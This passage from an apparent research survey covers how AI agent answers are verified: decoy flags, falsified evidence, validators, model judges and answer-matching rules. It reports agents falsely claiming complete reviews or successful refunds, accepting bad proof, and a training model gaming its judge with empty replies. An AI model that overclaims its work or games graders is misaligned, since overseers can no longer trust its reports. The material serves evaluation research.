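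In AgentLSD, this rule excluded nothing from the main comparison, because each of the three local models solved each of the five reported challenges at least twice. The bias comes from an earlier step, when the researchers used the clean trials to pick the three strongest local models and the five challenges with the highest solve rates. They then used the same trials as the baseline. The bias is probably small, since each choice rested on dozens of trials.

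GPT-OSS's losses look too large to be due to chance. With 19 solves in 25 clean trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true solve rate runs from about 57% to 89%, and 48% is below that range. Chance could explain the drops for Gemma and DeepSeek. These calculations are rough because they treat the five challenges as equally hard, but the paper reports no significance tests.

The published trap results also cover only five of the seven challenges and the default prompt, or about 1,170 of the 3,061 trials based on the study's design. Golinelli and colleagues say the longer prompt did not change their conclusions. They omitted two challenges with moderate solve rates to reduce uncertainty, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. The study also lacks a control that adds harmless text to the page, so longer pages could account for some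 of the extra effort, though the traps are short and the researchers expect this effect to be small.

Warning agents about decoys might help them considerably. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which a hacking agent identified 19% of open-source honeypots with an ordinary prompt and 97% with a prompt that listed telltale signs. Such a list may help much less with a decoy that nobody has catalogued.

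### ATOBench: false evidence about a real vulnerability

General advice to be suspicious was not enough in the *ATOBench* experiment (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told the agents to treat everything from the target as untrusted evidence and to report a vulnerability as verified only with concrete, reproducible proof. Each agent's answer was a written report on the vulnerabilities of OWASP Juice Shop, a practice website, rather than a flag.

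The agents connected to the site through a proxy. In half of the runs, the proxy changed certain responses from the site before they reached the agents. The site was equally vulnerable with and without the changes, and the researchers left at least one way to obtain true evidence of each vulnerability. Five models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2) each attempted three tasks 15 times with the changes and 15 times without, giving 450 runs in 225 matched pairs.

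A run counted as a success only if the record contained genuine evidence, the report presented the vulnerability as verified, and the evidence supported that claim. Software checked the record for the evidence. Model judges assessed the reports but were not shown the agent or condition, and a human expert then audited all 450 reports. The judges used GLM-5.2, which was also one of the five agents, but the human audit reduces this concern.

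| Vulnerability | What the changed response showed | When the proxy changed it | Success, unchanged | Success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the login or product search | A failed login or an empty list of results | Every recognised attack | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 0 of 75 |
| Access to another customer's basket | The agent's own basket, empty | First two attempts | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 30 of 75 (40.0%) |
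| Password hash inside a login token | A working token without the hash | First login only | 63 of 75 (84.0%) | 44 of 75 (58.7%) |

In the SQL injection task, the agents responded to the false evidence by taking more actions, with the median run having 14 more than its unchanged partner. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a substantially different approach, such as another type of attack, but none of these produced real evidence. Chen and colleagues also gave Kimi-K2.6 twice the usual time, and its reports confirmed the flaw in the product search in 15 of 18 unchanged runs and in none of the 18 changed ones.

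The 0% result reflects the experiment's design at least as much as the agents' judgement. An agent could get past the false basket or token by repeating its request. For SQL injection, the proxy falsified the result of every attack it recognised, and the workaround the researchers had verified was to rewrite the login attack with Unicode escape sequences so that the proxy missed it. The gap between 0% and 58.7% is therefore partly due to how easily an agent could get a true response.

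An agent that invents proof and one that correctly says it couldn't confirm anything also both count as zero in the success rate. In Kimi's longer runs, the second outcome was far more common. The judges found no positive claim about the product search in 15 of the 18 changed runs and were uncertain about the other three. The false evidence had mostly made the agent miss a real vulnerability.

Some agents accepted bad proof. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max tried dozens of SQL attacks without success, then searched for a percent sign and reported the result as verified SQL injection. The percent sign is a wildcard that matches anything in SQL text searches, so even a secure search box may return every product for it. The same model did better with the baskets. It first called the changed response a critical finding, then noticed that it was looking at its own basket again. It requested a different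 customer's basket and got real evidence.

A grader that compared the percent-sign report with a list of known flaws would have accepted its claim, because Juice Shop's search does have an SQL injection flaw. ATOBench rejected the claim because the evidence in the record did not support it.

### Why the effect on the score depends on the grader

AgentLSD's flag-checking service accepted only the true flag, so a fake one could prevent an agent from solving the challenge but never earn it a point. If the grader had checked only that a submission looked like `CTF{...}`, a fake flag would have counted as a solve.

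Suppose two agents each solve 70 of 100 challenges without traps. With traps, agent A submits the real flag in 60 runs and a fake one in 5 others, while agent B submits the real flag in 45 runs and a fake one in 40 others. A grader that requires the exact flag gives A 60 points and B 45, so both scores fall and the more careful agent leads. A grader that checks only the format gives A 65 and B 85, which puts B ahead and makes the traps appear to have raised its score from 70 to 85.

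The frameworks that stopped at `flag{...}` had this kind of check built in. Peng and colleagues could count those runs as failures because they examined the logs, but a developer who relied on the framework's success messages would have counted them as successes.

It is unknown how often AgentLSD's traps would lead to false positives under a weaker grader. Golinelli and colleagues recorded incorrect submissions and mention that some agents made them, but they publish no totals, either overall or for the false-validation traps. The flag-checking service receives every submission, so a benchmark with this design could report the number of fake flags submitted alongside the number of solves with almost no extra work.

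## Confirming an answer before it is submitted

A verifier has to reject decoys and other wrong answers without access to the reference answer. It can require evidence from the agent and test that evidence with ordinary code, or it can use a language model to judge the answer. With either method, the harness can let the agent keep proposing answers until the verifier accepts one.

### Replaying the agent's evidence

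XBOW's agents search real software for unknown vulnerabilities, so there is no list of right answers to check their reports against. According to Dolan-Gavitt, simply asking a model whether a reported vulnerability is real gives a very high rate of false positives. Letting the model run commands to confirm its findings did not fix the problem. In one of his examples, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine.

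XBOW instead requires a specific kind of evidence for each type of flaw. A validator program that uses no AI then checks the evidence.

| Claimed flaw | What the agent supplies | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files or running commands on the server | A secret string from a file outside the folders that the website serves | The string matches the one XBOW planted |
| Making the server fetch pages from its internal network | A secret string from a web server that only the target can reach | The string matches the one XBOW planted |
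| Cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser | A web address | An automated browser opens the address, and the expected message box appears on the target's site |
| Open redirect, a link on a trusted site that leads somewhere else | A web address | The address starts on the target's site and ends on a domain that XBOW chose |
| SQL injection | Two requests that make the database wait, one for one second and one for five | The validator sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time |

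The agent can adapt the two timed requests to the application, for example by encoding them in base64 if the website expects that. The validator still only has to send them and time the replies. The second request guards against a website that is merely slow, because a slow server delays both by a similar amount. A random stall of about four seconds could still cause a false confirmation, though repeating the pair would make that unlikely.

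A planted secret is the strongest evidence in the table because nobody can guess the string. XBOW can plant it automatically when it runs its own copy of the software. For subtler flaws, such as one customer having access to another's private profile, a person plants it by hand. XBOW can't put a file on a live server that belongs to somebody else. The browser checks still work there, but XBOW has to use heuristics for file reading and SQL injection, and these produce somewhat more false positives.

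Designers can also trade false positives against missed findings. For a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server, a lenient validator requires one web request that returns `/etc/passwd`, the standard list of user accounts on Unix-like systems. Many agents could supply that, but a harmless page might also return such text, for instance a tutorial that shows a sample file. A stricter validator requires a Python script that takes any filename and returns that file from the server. This rules out the tutorial page, but it also rejects an agent that has found a real flaw and can't write a general script to exploit it, so both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate fall.

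XBOW used its validators on software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs. It planted secrets in each selected program and attacked it 100 times for each applicable type of flaw. With that many attacks, even a fairly good validator would let false claims through. If every attack on a sound program ended in a false claim and the validator accepted 1% of them, it would accept at least one false claim for 63% of the sound programs, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

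At the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities to software maintainers, and 22 had received an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About 650 more findings were waiting to be reported, because finding maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate. Dolan-Gavitt doesn't say how many reports maintainers rejected, so the "zero false positives" in his title is not a measured rate.

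A validator that checks for a planted secret can still accept a false positive. Many web applications for home storage devices deliberately let the user read any file on the device, so an agent can retrieve the planted file through intended behaviour, without finding a vulnerability. Agents also sometimes satisfied a validator without finding a real flaw, mainly where XBOW had not planted a secret.

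### Asking a model whether the answer is right

The easiest check is to believe an agent that says it has finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how unreliable this is. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service's code. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Software then searched the record of each run for text from each file, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared.

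In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. It admitted this in its final report in only 152 of those runs. In 409 it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention the gap. A verifier that rejected only the reviews in which the agent admitted a gap would therefore have had a false-positive rate of 80.4%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

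Smyth and colleagues then required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional copies of a model that report back to the first. More runs covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still did not disclose that they were incomplete. The study has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The percentages therefore do not carry over to ordinary tasks.

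Agents also often claim success falsely when a task requires them to change something in a system. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark's programs checked whether each run had left the system in the right state. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in just under half of the failed runs, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

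The rate was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system too. This may discourage false claims or expose them before the run ends. Advani is cautious about this explanation because the telecom result comes from one set of tasks and only 15 false claims.

Advani tested whether a second model can catch an agent's false claims of success, and the five judge models he tried did poorly. He gave them records of successful runs and of runs with a false claim of success, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the record without the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to take confident language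 as evidence of completion. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled runs, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that it found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of runs for human review, while the best judge found only 13%. That comparison is unfair because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test set were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. The classifier still leads on AUROC, which does not depend on how common false successes are. But the classifier needs fresh training data for each setting, since its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

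A model can give a better-informed verdict if it can inspect the result instead of reading about it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that opens files and web pages after an agent has finished a desktop task. The verifier may not change anything, so the harness can run it several times on the same machine without restoring the machine's earlier state.

### When a model writes the check

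A model can also write a program that checks the answer. This removes the influence of confident language, but the program may be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) had agents write verifiers for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Depending on the agent software, the verifiers accepted only 30% to 52% of the benchmark's reference solutions. They were better at rejecting wrong answers, catching 64% to 100% of submissions in which nothing had been done and 63% to 94% of reference solutions that the researchers had cut short or corrupted so that they failed the official tests.

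At the weak end of these ranges, an acceptance is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. One set-up accepted 39% of reference solutions and gave the wrong verdict, or none, on 37% of the damaged ones. If it accepted all of that 37%, T and F would be almost equal, and its verdicts would provide almost no information.

*VerifierBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in all 36 combinations of model and software it tested. The generated verifiers recognised valid solutions less reliably than invalid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. These verifiers contained requirements the task did not justify. Some agents had tested their verifier only on solutions that met those requirements, and others had never confirmed that it could accept anything.

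Checks that people build and maintain can also be more prone to reject right answers than to accept wrong ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in one benchmark's checking programs. Of these, 24 made the programs reject right answers and two made them accept wrong ones. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model for the discrepancy.

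### Checking each step as the agent works

Some harnesses have a model approve individual actions so that a mistake does not reach the final answer. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tried this on 30 of the XBOW challenges. An evaluator model scored the agent's stated reason for each action and could block the action up to three times. Successful runs rose from 45 to 50 out of 90, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluator did not see the full record of the run, so it could reject an implausible action but could not judge whether the attack as a whole made sense. Successful runs rose to 53 when the researchers added a planner to give both models a common plan.

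Checking every step can also waste money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a small model to compare alternative next actions for a coding agent, but only at steps where a separate filter predicts that the comparison will help. It intervened at 3.43% of steps and raised the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the original cost. Checking all steps cost much more and did not consistently improve results.

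### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Any of these verifiers can serve as a filter. If the verifier rejects an answer, the agent starts the task again, a method called resampling. Enough retries usually produce a right answer, but the verifier may accept a wrong one first.

Suppose each attempt is independent and right with probability p. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability pT and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)F. Call the probability of rejection R, which is 1 − pT − (1 − p)F. The process ends with a right answer on the first attempt with probability pT, on the second with probability R × pT, and so on. The total is

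pT + R·pT + R²·pT + … = pT / (1 − R) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

This is the precision of a single accepted answer. More attempts lead to more submissions, but the share that are right stays the same. The table shows the result for a verifier with T = 0.95 and F = 0.10.

| p | Attempts allowed | Runs that end in a right submission | Runs that end in a wrong submission | No submission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
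| 0.2 | 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | Unlimited | 70.4% | 29.6% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.9% | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 11.6% | 59.6% | 28.8% | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | Unlimited | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0% | 0.16 |

If wrong submissions carry no penalty, retrying is worthwhile. On the easier task, it raises the share of runs with a right submission from 19% to 70%. But if the penalty for a wrong submission is four times the reward for a right one, an accepted answer is worth submitting only when precision is above 80%. No number of retries raises precision that high, so the best policy is to submit nothing.

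A perfect verifier removes this limit because every answer it accepts is right (F = 0). *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a task with n steps, each of which the agent gets wrong with probability ε. If the harness repeats each step until a perfect verifier accepts it, the agent finishes the task with no errors after an average of n/(1 − ε) attempts. At an error rate of 50%, that is only twice the minimum of n.

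*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly distinguishes checking the same answer again from drawing a new one. If the harness in the example above requires each answer to pass two independent checks, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01, and precision for the task with p = 0.02 rises from 0.16 to 0.65.

Shared errors undo this gain. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma accepted by both the model proposing a proof and the model checking it.

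### How many retries help in practice

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the limit on short Python programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks whose tests cover only part of what each program should do. They used those tests as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were right using the much larger test sets in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

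The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. Weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and a larger share of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy without a verifier, so they can't match GPT-4o by resampling, however many programs they generate.

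Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value to each right submission and a penalty to each wrong one. When the penalty was four times the value, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though generating an attempt carried no penalty.

Tasks differ in difficulty, which is why the first few attempts are worth making and later ones are not. An agent usually solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. The formula for a single task can't account for this pattern, because precision on a single task doesn't change from one attempt to the next.

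The paper includes a simple model of this, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves those 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is hard | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Precision |
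|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 42% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a right one, the agent should stop after two attempts.

The models and benchmarks in these experiments are old, but the arithmetic does not depend on them. How quickly precision falls does depend on the setting. It fell much more slowly for the Code Llama models than for Llama-3.1-70B, and Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason. They also used human-written tests and assumed that these never reject a correct program.

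They considered false negatives less serious because the agent can try again. They noted that retrying doesn't help if a verifier rejects every right answer to a task, but they did not know whether that happens in practice. *VerifierBench* shows that it does when models write the verifiers. Retrying on such a task can only use up the budget or end with a wrong answer.

### Better verifiers and other ways to choose

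Later work does not dispute the limit and has mostly tried to improve the verifier or the rule for choosing an answer. The benefit of a better verifier is easy to underestimate. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If such verifiers accepted every right answer and one answer in five were right, precision would be 25%, 33% and 50%, so even the strictest would accept as many wrong answers as right ones.

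For code, one remedy is to look for more revealing tests. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses an agent to search for valid inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. Such an input can expose a wrong program that passes the benchmark's own tests. This lowers F directly, and the benchmark's maintainers can add the input to its tests.

Many verifiers give a score rather than a yes or no, so the harness can set a threshold for accepting an answer. Raising the threshold reduces both T and F, and F may fall faster. Suppose a stricter threshold changes T from 0.95 to 0.50 and F from 0.10 to 0.01. At p = 0.02, precision rises from 16% to 51%, but the agent needs about 51 attempts on average instead of 9. In this case, extra computing does improve accuracy, because it allows the additional attempts that the stricter threshold requires. *Test-time Verification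 via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites work by Dorner and colleagues on this trade-off between accuracy and computing.

Another approach combines several weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the remaining room for improvement as the difference between the share of tasks where at least one of K answers is right and the share where the chosen answer is right. With p = 0.2 and ten answers, the first share is 89%. In the earlier table, the harness chose a right answer in 67% of runs, which leaves a gap of 22 points that a perfect verifier would close without any improvement in the agent.

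Guiding a search with a scoring verifier can also do harm as the search grows. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used verifiers to choose which partial solutions two 7-billion-parameter models should continue. This beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but did worse when there were many. The verifiers sometimes discarded every line of reasoning that could have led to the right answer, whereas an agent that simply retries starts afresh each time.

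*VerifiAgent* (2025) cites a more optimistic argument by Setlur and colleagues that methods with a verifier scale more robustly than methods without one. This is compatible with the results above, because an imperfect verifier can be better than none and still set a limit that more attempts can't overcome.

### What a submission tool gives away

An agent that learns the grader's verdict can use the grader as a verifier. If a submission tool returns "correct" or "incorrect" and lets the agent continue, the agent can find the answer by trying possibilities, without doing the task. How well this works depends on the number of possible answers and the number of attempts.

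| Type of answer | Possible answers | Success by guessing, one attempt | Five attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 50% | 100%, after at most two | 100% |
| Whole number from 1 to 20 | 20 | 5% | 25% | 100%, after at most 20 |
| Random flag with 12 hexadecimal digits | About 280 trillion | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | About 8,900 years to try them all at 1,000 per second |

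Guessing can raise a score substantially. If an agent can solve a share *s* of tasks, each task has *m* equally likely answers, and the agent is allowed *a* guesses on each task it can't solve, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*/*m*. With *s* = 0.4 and ten possible answers, one guess gives an expected score of 46% and three guesses give 58%. If a yes-or-no question allows two attempts, any agent that tries both answers gets it right, so a correct result doesn't show whether the agent could solve the task.

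Even a random flag can be guessed if the agent knows part of it. An agent that has recovered ten of the twelve digits can find the other two in at most 256 submissions. If the tool also returned the number of correct leading digits, which a plain "incorrect" does not reveal, the agent could work out the whole flag one digit at a time, in at most 12 × 16 = 192 submissions.

Feedback also makes decoys easier to deal with. If an agent has found six strings that look like flags, it can submit all six and see which one the grader accepts. The same applies to answers that an imperfect verifier has accepted. In the earlier example with p = 0.02, a single accepted answer had a 16% chance of being right. If the harness can submit five such answers, produced independently, the chance that at least one is right rises to 59% with the same verifier.

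A designer who wants to measure whether the agent knows when it has succeeded should allow only one submission, or record the verdict without showing it to the agent. If the goal is only to test whether the agent can break into a system, allowing unlimited submissions of a long random flag does little harm. Short answers need a strict limit on submissions in either case.

### What security benchmarks allow

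Security evaluations differ in how they handle submissions, and they often publish the number of runs per task but not any limit on submissions within a run. An extra run differs from an extra submission because a new run usually starts over with no memory of earlier ones, while an agent that submits again within the same run keeps everything it has learned.

| Evaluation | What happens after a wrong submission | Limit within a run | Runs per task |
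|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* | The agent continues | 20 rounds of interaction by default | 12 by default |
| AgentLSD | The agent learns the verdict and continues | 30 minutes and 200 turns | 5 for each combination of model, challenge and condition |
| The lab exercise from the CTF course | The agent can try again | Five wrong attempts, then the challenge locks | Not applicable |
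| Bouchari and colleagues | The run has ended, because printing a flag is an exit condition | 50 steps | 3, or 1 for Claude Code |

*Dynamic Risk Assessments* describes its procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts until it solves the challenge or runs out of rounds. The outer loop erases the agent's memory and starts a new run, until one succeeds or the agent reaches the maximum number of runs. Neither loop has a separate limit on submissions.

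The usual score, called pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The paper lists the k that other evaluations used: 3 for the benchmark Cybench, 5 for NYU CTF Bench, 10 for a government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (which OpenAI computed from 16 runs per task), and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores with different values of k are not comparable. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its runs on a challenge would have a pass@3 of 49%, a pass@12 of 93% and a pass@30 of 99.9%.

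*Dynamic Risk Assessments* defends repeated attempts by arguing that a real attacker can make them too, and that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". This is correct when the answer is a random flag and a service confirms it, but less convincing for attacks on real systems. XBOW had to build a separate validator for each type of flaw, and even those accepted intended behaviour as a vulnerability. Some targets also limit retries, for example by locking an account after several failed logins. The paper calls such environments stateful and allows only one run in them.

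Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds can also hide differences between agents. Bouchari and colleagues ran three versions of their agent three times on 30 challenges, and each version solved 19 challenges at least once. The basic agent solved 12 challenges in all three runs, the version with an evaluator solved 14, and the version with both an evaluator and a planner solved 16.

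## Comparing answers with a reference, by rule or by model

An agent's score depends on how the grader decides whether a submission matches the reference answer. A random flag is easy to check because there is only one way to write it. Most other answers are numbers, names or formulas that an agent can write correctly in many ways. (Code and changes to a system usually need tests or a check of the final state instead.) To allow for this variation, a grader can use looser matching rules or a model judge. Both options accept more right answers, but they usually accept some wrong ones too.

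### Matching by rule

Benchmarks do most of their matching with five rules, which the table lists roughly from strictest to loosest. The examples with 180 minutes and 0.5π come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of graders for mathematics.

| Rule | A right answer it rejects | A wrong answer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | `180 minutes`, when the reference is `3 hours` | `03/04` meaning 4 March, when the reference is `03/04` meaning 3 April |
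| Match after normalising | `United States`, when the reference is `USA` | `35`, when the reference is `3.5` and the grader deletes punctuation |
| Substring match | `1200 people`, when the reference is `1,200` | A reply that lists every possible answer |
| Numeric tolerance of 2% | 0.333, when the reference is 1/3 rounded to 0.3 | $3,041.67, when the reference is $3,100 |
| Symbolic equivalence | `0.5π`, when the reference is `90°` | `x² − 5x + 6`, when the task is to factorise that expression |

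Normalising means converting both strings to a common form before comparing them, for example by ignoring case and deleting spaces and punctuation. A conversion is safe only if what it removes carries no meaning. Ignoring case is safe for the web shop's flag because the random part is hexadecimal, but it would make the checker accept wrong strings for a flag that mixes capitals and small letters.

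A substring match accepts any reply that contains the reference. Zhu and colleagues list three ways this goes wrong. The reply may negate the answer ("not refundable" contains "refundable"), it may list all the possibilities, or the reference may be so short that a guess matches it. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, a reply that contains all 20 numbers always passes. The usual remedy is to tell the agent to put its final answer in a marked place, and to compare only that part with the reference. Zhu and colleagues then count a reply in the wrong format as a genuine failure, which is reasonable as long as the task states the format.

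Numeric graders accept an answer *x* if it is close enough to the reference *r*, typically if |*x* − *r*| ≤ *t*|*r*| for some tolerance *t*. The dollar figures in the table are from Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January. An agent that divides the yearly cost of $36,500 by twelve gets $3,041.67, which is wrong by 1.9%, so a 2% tolerance accepts it. The same shortcut is wrong by 8.6% in February, so the grader would reject it. The right tolerance therefore depends on the mistakes that agents are likely to make. A relative tolerance also permits no deviation when the reference is zero, while a fixed tolerance of 0.001 would accept 0 when the reference is 0.0003.

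To check symbolic equivalence, the grader extracts the final answer from the reply, converts it and the reference into mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. Any of these steps can fail. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a widely used checker of this kind, can misjudge answers with unusual formatting and problems with several answers. Conversion can also alter the reference, so that the grader compares the reply with a different answer from the one the problem's author wrote. The error in the factorising example is of another kind, because the two expressions are equal but the agent hasn't factorised anything.

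### How often matching rules err

Matching errors can raise or lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found that flaws in string matching inflated agents' measured performance on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, by 5.2%. They also cite an analysis by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which hidden assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based mathematics checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets, collected two answers per problem and had GPT-4o label each answer as matching the reference or not. These labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. On answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model at the time, all three checkers had a precision above 99%, but their average true-positive rate (T) was 86%. That average fell to 78% on the hardest dataset, and one checker's rate was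 47% on a separate set of general science questions.

If four in five answers were right, a precision of 99% and a true-positive rate (T) of 86% would allow a false-positive rate (F) of up to about 3.5%. Even then, most of the grader's errors were clearly rejections of right answers.

T also fell as the models producing the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers tend to be more complicated to write. A grader like this lowers a good agent's score more than a poor one's, even though it applies the same rule to both.

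One remedy is to keep the rule and send only the rejected answers to a model. In the study's data, about one in six answers that one checker rejected was right. A 7-billion-parameter model recovered 59% of these right answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. A smaller model trained for the task recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. The combination accepts an answer if either check accepts it, so it can raise T but never lower F.

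*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the rule-based checker Math-Verify with 13 model-based checkers on 168 cases, and also trained models on the verdicts of both kinds of checker. A strong model-based checker mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. The choice of checker matters less on math contest problems, probably because so many of their answers are plain numbers.

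### What a model judge is given and what it returns

A judge that compares a short answer with a reference usually receives the question, the reference and the reply, and returns yes or no. Judging a whole agent run is harder because there may be no reference. In a sample prompt from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the judge receives the instruction and the record of the run, and must analyze errors and inconsistencies and end with a verdict of true or false.

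*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on web agents. It collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, and an expert from a team of six labelled each run. Some judges received the agent's stated reasons and actions, along with the final page as either a screenshot or a text outline. Another received a model-written summary of how the pages had changed and returned a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

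Dividing a grader's T by its precision gives the number of runs it passes for each run that really succeeded. The last column below shows this ratio for some of the results.

| Grader | Precision | T | Runs passed per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, with a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the same outline | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
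| Llama 3.3 70B, with a summary of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

The official rules understated success by a third, and every judge in the table overstated it. An average of the two might look accurate, but only because the errors cancel out, and it would be little help in identifying which runs had succeeded.

These judges are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. A more lasting result is that including the final page helped little. GPT-4o mini's precision was 60.7% when given neither the screenshot nor the outline, 64.5% with the screenshot alone and 62.1% with both. It must have based its verdicts mostly on the agent's own account of what it was doing.

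### Missing evidence and persuasive wording

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts the errors of phone-agent judges by cause. Several false negatives occur because the judge lacked or overlooked evidence. It may look only at the last screenshot and miss an earlier step, or the agent may have changed a setting that no screenshot shows. False positives often occur because the judge accepts real but insufficient evidence, such as a final screen that resembles the right one, a partly completed task, or a hotel booking when the user asked for the cheapest hotel.

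Wording can mislead a judge even when the evidence is available. Advani, whose results on customer-service agents appeared earlier, also tested judges on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. He compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted failure. A judge that ignored the wording would rate the two groups about equally, giving an AUROC near 0.5. Across 25 combinations of judge and input, the AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, which means the judges consistently rated the runs that admitted failure as worse.

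In an extreme test, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten replies with no content (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judges had the question and the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the reply didn't match. Every reply was wrong, so a judge's F is the share it accepted. On questions from a range of subjects, F averaged 66% for Llama 3 70B, 51% for Qwen2.5-72B, 10% for GPT-4o and below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4. On another set of questions, o1 accepted one of the ten replies 11% of the time.

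The researchers found the problem when a model in training stopped answering questions and produced only empty replies, because its judge rewarded them. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably. Training the judge on examples of empty replies brought F close to zero.

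A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts this weakness. Huang and colleagues found that some judges they had trained to be more accurate were easier to exploit when another model learned from their verdicts. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were also easier to fool with meaningless text than judges that gave a verdict directly. As a simple precaution, an evaluation can use ordinary code to reject replies with no extractable answer before the judge sees them.

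### MBABench-2.0: many narrow questions

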